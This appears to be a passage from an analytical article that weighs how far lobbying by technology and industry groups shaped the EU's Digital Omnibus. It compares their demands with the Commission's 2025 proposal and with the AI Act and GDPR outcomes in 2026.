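CCIA wanted the AI Act to apply at least 12 months after guidance, codes or standards became available. DIGITALEUROPE wanted 12 months from the publication of the standards, and Meta wanted to "first pause the implementation and enforcement" of the whole law. The Digital Omnibus proposal adopted the link to standards but not the general pause. The duties for general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025, stayed in force.

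*Registration.* DIGITALEUROPE wanted to "abolish the mandatory registration of AI systems". Dot Europe, another association with large technology companies among its members, asked to drop it only for exempted systems, which are on the high-risk list but which their providers judge harmless. The Commission proposed the same change as Dot Europe.

The two campaign groups overstate slightly when they write that this would have removed any possibility of public oversight. Providers would still have had to document their reasoning and show it to an authority on request, though the authority would first have had to know that the system existed.

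*Sensitive data for bias checks.* A provider needs to know candidates' ethnicity to find out whether its recruitment software marks down candidates of one ethnic group. The GDPR protects such data especially strictly, but the 2024 Act let providers of high-risk systems use it for this purpose. Google asked to extend the permission to "all AI systems and general purpose AI models". The Information Technology Industry Council asked for the same extension, and the Commission proposed it.

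Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl argue that statistical corrections for bias often fail and would give companies an excuse to collect more sensitive data. The passage they quote from the proposal covers only high-risk providers, who were already allowed to use such data for this purpose. The next paragraph of the proposal extends that permission to others. They also don't mention that the Commission had loosened the test for using the data from "strictly necessary" to "necessary", which would have helped their case.

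### The data protection items

The comparison has five more items on the GDPR and the cookie rules. Three of them bear most directly on AI.

The first proposed change concerns what counts as personal data. Suppose a hospital replaces its patients' names with codes and sends the file to a research company. The hospital can still identify the patients, but the company can't. Under the proposal, the file would not be personal data for the company, so the GDPR would not apply to the company's use of it. DIGITALEUROPE had asked for a clarification that coded data "is not personal data when recipients cannot reasonably re-identify individuals". The privacy organisation noyb and others objected that each company could then decide for itself whether the law applied to it.

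The wording resembles the demand, but it may have come from a court ruling. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about a bank resolution authority, that coded data is not necessarily personal for a recipient who can't identify anyone. The Commission presented its change as putting that ruling into law. Critics say the change goes further than the ruling, since data would not become personal for the seller merely because a later buyer could identify the people in it.

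The most common request was about using personal data to train AI. A company needs a legal basis to use personal data, such as consent or "legitimate interest", which lets it use the data without asking if its interest outweighs the effect on the people concerned. The proposal named developing and operating AI as a purpose that can qualify as a legitimate interest, and people who didn't want their data used would have to object. CCIA wanted the EU to "reaffirm the role of legitimate interest", and DIGITALEUROPE wanted to "reinforce" it. The national data protection authorities had already accepted in a joint opinion of December 2024 that legitimate interest can justify training, depending on the case.

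The last of the three concerns decisions that a computer makes alone, such as refusing a loan. The GDPR forbids these with a few exceptions, for example where the decision is necessary for a contract. The Commission proposed that such a decision could count as necessary even if a person could have made it. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl think the insurance industry, more than technology companies, was "decisive" here. Insurance Europe wanted the rule to become a right that people can invoke, instead of "an ex-ante prohibition".

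In its quote on this rule, CCIA complains only that the rule's definitions overlap with those of other laws, so its complaint doesn't really match the proposed change. The insurers didn't get all they wanted either, because the proposed text still allowed automated decisions only under listed conditions. The campaign groups also overstate the 2023 court ruling that they say the change might undermine. The court held that calculating a credit score already counts as an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily, which brings the score under the GDPR's restrictions. It did not forbid banks to use credit scores.

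### Why a match proves little

The comparison involves taking the changes the Commission made and looking for someone who had wanted them, which will nearly always produce a match. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law could be changed in 50 ways and that each of 20 organisations asks for ten of these changes at random. The chance that none of them asks for a particular change is 0.8^20, or about 1%. Almost every change would therefore have a supporter even if officials read none of the letters, and the Commission heard from far more than 20 organisations.

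The organisations didn't choose at random, of course, and a demand that every large technology company repeats carries more weight than one that appears once. But other people repeated the same demands. On the delay, small firms, several governments and most businesses in the consultation agreed with CCIA, and they had a good reason, since the standards really were late. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains the postponement by this problem alone. (As a standards body, it has little reason to mention lobbying, and some reason to stress how much firms need standards.)

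The comparison doesn't rule out an effect of lobbying either. Officials may have had several good reasons to act and still have picked the remedy that the best-connected companies suggested. The comparison can't separate the effect of those reasons from the effect of lobbying, but other evidence in the same documents helps a little.

### Better tests, applied

Copied wording, as with the confidentiality clause for data centres that Microsoft and DIGITALEUROPE proposed, is stronger evidence of lobbying influence than a shared aim. The examples compared here include no equally clear case from the omnibus. The closest concerns people's right to a copy of their data. In August 2025 Google sent the German government a draft amendment to Article 12(5) of the GDPR that would let companies refuse requests involving "a disproportionate effort". The Commission later proposed to amend the same sentence,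 but to let companies refuse if a person "abuses" the right for purposes other than protecting their data. Germany had asked for this ground in its position paper, which is therefore a more likely source than Google's draft.

On cookies, Google asked for an exception for websites that measure their own audience, and the Digital Omnibus contains one. The Commission had included a very similar exception in the ePrivacy Regulation it proposed in 2017, which failed. Google also wanted an exception for limiting how often someone sees the same advert, but the Commission didn't propose one.

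The requests the Commission refused matter as much as those it granted. Meta had asked lawmakers to remove the rules for general-purpose models, the part of the Act that affects it most, but the Commission left their substance unchanged. The Commission also kept its own power to write common specifications, which DIGITALEUROPE wanted to delete. These refusals would be hard to explain if the largest companies had dictated the AI proposal. They don't show that the granted requests were unimportant, however, because lobbyists may ask for more than they expect to get.

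The comparison with industry demands is most persuasive for the registration change. The Commission had a plausible stated case for most of the AI changes, but almost none for this one, because its own officials put the saving at less than €150,000 a year across the whole EU. Two associations had asked for the change, and the weak official reason makes lobbying a more convincing explanation.

A full impact assessment would have made this comparison easier, because it has to set out the alternatives and compare them. Turki (2026) notes in *Digitaler Omnibus* that the Commission skipped one for the package. Officials instead published a staff document with savings estimates, which doesn't explain why dropping the register entry would be better than shortening it, the solution that lawmakers later chose. The missing assessment isn't evidence of regulatory capture, since governments were pressing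 the Commission to hurry, but it leaves outsiders unable to tell what officials would have done without pressure from companies. Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė (2026) did some of the assessment work afterwards in *Possible Overlaps Between Different Legal Acts in the Field of Digital Legislation*, a study commissioned by Parliament's internal market committee. It separates the changes that only cut administration from those that recalibrate safeguards. A European Trade Union Institute study concludes that the proposal weakens workers' data rights.

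### Who met whom

Companies far outnumbered civil society groups in the Commission's online discussion of the AI Act in September 2025, so officials were more likely to hear the companies' version of a problem first.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl counted 38 meetings between Meta and far-right MEPs from the 2024 election to January 2026, compared with one in the whole previous term. In the week of 8 December 2025, Meta met four far-right MEPs, and most of the meeting entries mention the omnibus. Google joined a dinner in Strasbourg hosted by six MEPs from the French National Rally a few days after the Commission published the omnibus.

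The rise in Meta's meetings with far-right MEPs is probably real but smaller than it looks. Until late 2023, only MEPs with a formal role in a law had to publish their meetings, so the earlier figure of one is almost certainly too low. The count includes the European Conservatives and Reformists, which some people wouldn't call far-right, and the parties counted gained seats in 2024. The comparison omits Meta's meetings with other parties, so readers can't tell what share the 38 make up. A company that wants a majority for looser rules has reason to meet MEPs who already favour them, and the Greens' account of the April talks suggests that such a majority was available.

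### What the companies replied

The Business and Human Rights Centre invited eight of the companies and associations named in the comparison to respond. It lists no reply from Google, Meta or Microsoft, and CCIA declined to comment. Most of the replies it published concern the planned consumer law instead.

The companies' silence doesn't mean much here, because the quotes come largely from papers they published themselves and they have never hidden that they wanted these changes. It would have been more useful to ask them which of their requests the Commission had refused.

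### From demand to law

The Commission only proposes legislation, so the final text is a better guide to what companies obtained. The table compares their main requests on the AI Act with the Commission's proposal and with the law the European Union published in July 2026. The last row shows a change that none of the companies in the comparison had asked for.

| Demand | Commission, November 2025 | Adopted law, July 2026 |
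|---|---|---|
| Start high-risk duties 12 months after the standards (CCIA, DIGITALEUROPE) | Start linked to standards, with latest dates | Fixed dates: 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 |
| No registration of exempted systems (Dot Europe, DIGITALEUROPE) | Granted | Refused, but the entry is shorter |
| Sensitive data for bias checks in all AI (Google) | Granted, where "necessary" | Granted, where "strictly necessary" and under six conditions |
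| Apply AI rules to machines only through machinery law (48 associations) | Not proposed | Granted, with equivalent requirements due by 2 August 2028 |
| The same for medical devices (48 associations) | Not proposed | Refused, but the Commission must identify duplicate duties that can be limited |
| Remove the rules for general-purpose models (Meta) | Not proposed | Refused |
| Delete the power to write common specifications (DIGITALEUROPE) | Not proposed | Refused |
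| Ban on AI that makes sexual deepfakes | Not proposed | Banned from 2 December 2026 |

The Digital Omnibus gave companies the delay they wanted, but with fixed dates. DIGITALEUROPE had proposed that each requirement apply 12 months after its standard was published, however late that was. The standard on quality management appeared in October 2026, which gives firms more than the 12 months they asked for. Providers of stand-alone systems will have less than 12 months to prepare for any standard published after 2 December 2026.

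The register survived because the governments put it back in their March position. In January, the EU's data protection authorities had advised against abolishing it. The preamble calls registration of these systems "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". But the law deleted two items from each entry: the list of member states where the system is on sale, and the short summary of why the provider considers it harmless. Providers still have to name the legal condition they rely on. A journalist who looks up a CV-sorting program will find that the provider thinks it does only a narrow task, but won't find the provider's reasoning, which authorities can still request.

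Lawmakers also tightened the bias provision. Outside the high-risk tier, a developer may use sensitive data to address bias only if that bias is likely to harm people's health, safety or rights, or to lead to illegal discrimination. The developer must show that other data, including synthetic data, wouldn't be enough. It must also keep the sensitive data from other parties and delete them once it has corrected the bias. The provision doesn't permit the use of sensitive data for training in general. The final text therefore gives much less reason to fear that companies could gather sensitive data to train their systems, though that fear may have been reasonable in January.

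### Machines and medical devices

The machinery exemption is better evidence of successful lobbying than anything in the January comparison, because the Commission's proposal didn't contain it. Associations kept asking for an exemption, Parliament took up a broader version, the talks broke down over it, and the final law exempted only machinery. Machine-building is a large German industry, and the Greens blamed the German government for the breakdown. Somebody who wanted the exemption changed the result between November and May, but this sequence doesn't show whether the associations convinced the government or it already agreed with them.

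How much the machine makers gained isn't clear yet. The Commission must copy the AI Act's requirements on matters such as data, human oversight and quality management into the machinery law by 2 August 2028, the day the Act's own rules start for other products. Until machinery standards for AI exist, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act. The exemption will have weakened the rules if the Commission waters down the requirements, but if it copies them faithfully, firms will have one procedure instead of two and workers will be as well protected as before.

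Makers of medical devices, toys and lifts will wait longer for relief. By August 2027 the Commission must specify which of the Act's duties it can limit because a product law already provides equal or better protection, but it may not lower the overall level of protection. This addresses the complaint about duplicate work fairly directly, though the details are not yet settled. For 18 months, the bodies that already certify medical devices may also assess AI under certain conditions, which should shorten the queue for approval.

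### What nobody in industry asked for

The Commission's proposal didn't mention sexual deepfakes. Around the turn of the year, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, produced large numbers of sexualised images of real women and of children. MEPs and governments then added a ban to the omnibus. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) puts this ban ahead of any simplification in its report of the governments' final vote.

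The ban is fairly narrow. It covers realistic images, video or audio of identifiable people without their explicit consent, and material showing child sexual abuse. A provider breaks it if it intends the system to produce such content, or if the content is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. A user breaks it only by trying to make such content. The preamble allows systems that are technically capable of producing it if their safeguards are adequate. Few companies would have opposed such a ban in public, so its adoption is weak evidence of how much they influenced less visible clauses.

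The law also gave the AI Office exclusive supervision of AI systems built on a model from the same corporate group, and of AI embedded in the largest platforms and search engines. National authorities keep some areas, such as policing, border control and finance. This addresses Meta's complaint about dealing with many authorities, but the single authority is stronger. It can inspect premises, order access to AI systems, and impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a company refuses to comply.

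### Where the data protection part stands

None of the GDPR changes are law yet. Two parliamentary committees, one for industry and one for civil liberties, share responsibility for them, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. EU governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced it as a simplification of data protection, privacy and cyber reporting.

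EU member states rejected the Commission's new definition of personal data. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they kept the existing definition and added standards for replacing names with codes. The change DIGITALEUROPE requested is therefore in the Commission's proposal but not in the governments' version. The Irish minister Helen McEntee said the agreement would simplify the rules while "maintaining high standards for data privacy", according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

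On AI training, governments stayed much closer to what companies wanted. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org, describes their position as opening up personal data for training. Two weeks earlier, the site's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reported that the governments were likely to approve what campaign groups call a blanket permission. In *KI* (2026), noyb called a leaked draft of the plan "digital expropriation".

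Parliament is still divided. noyb's *Ranking* (2026) analyses more than 1,000 of MEPs' proposed amendments to the GDPR and cookie rules, and grades members by whether they would strengthen or reduce privacy. It would be a good starting point for a comparison like LobbyPlag's in 2013, because anyone could check the amendments against the companies' papers before the vote. According to Svenskt Näringsliv's *Digital Omnibus*, talks in Parliament had paused by early December because of a split within the EPP, the largest group. Once Parliament agrees on a position, it still has to negotiate with the governments, so the current GDPR will apply for some time.

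### Nobody is satisfied

Svenskt Näringsliv, the Confederation of Swedish Enterprise, complained in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the governments were retreating from simplification and that the package had taken a step in completely the wrong direction. The Nordic business federations have since proposed seven amendments to strengthen the package. Digital-rights groups object that the simplification drive goes too far, as Stan reported in July.

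Rights groups have been alarmed from the start. noyb called the GDPR proposal "the biggest attack on privacy rights in years" on the day it appeared, according to Agence Europe's *‘omnibus’ simplification package marks start of long battle over EU’s digital framework*. After the AI part had passed, EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026) criticised the "weak evidence" and "rushed process" behind a package it sees as deregulation. The criticism of the process is hard to answer, because the Commission estimated the savings from delay but not the loss of protection. It is fair to say that the delay weakens the AI rules, but less fair to say the same of the changes to the register and the bias rules, which lawmakers partly restored.

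Lawyers who advise companies see the AI changes as much less dramatic. Steptoe's *The European Commission published its proposed reform of the EU data protection* told clients in 2025 that the proposals would not substantially alter the Act's obligations. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* says the final law doesn't overhaul the Act's structure or its approach to risk. Law firms have some interest in saying so, because clients who think the rules are gone have less reason to pay for advice. But the text of the law supports them. The thirty-person firm that ranks job applicants has 16 more months to comply and a shorter documentation form, and in December 2027 it will face nearly the same requirements as before.
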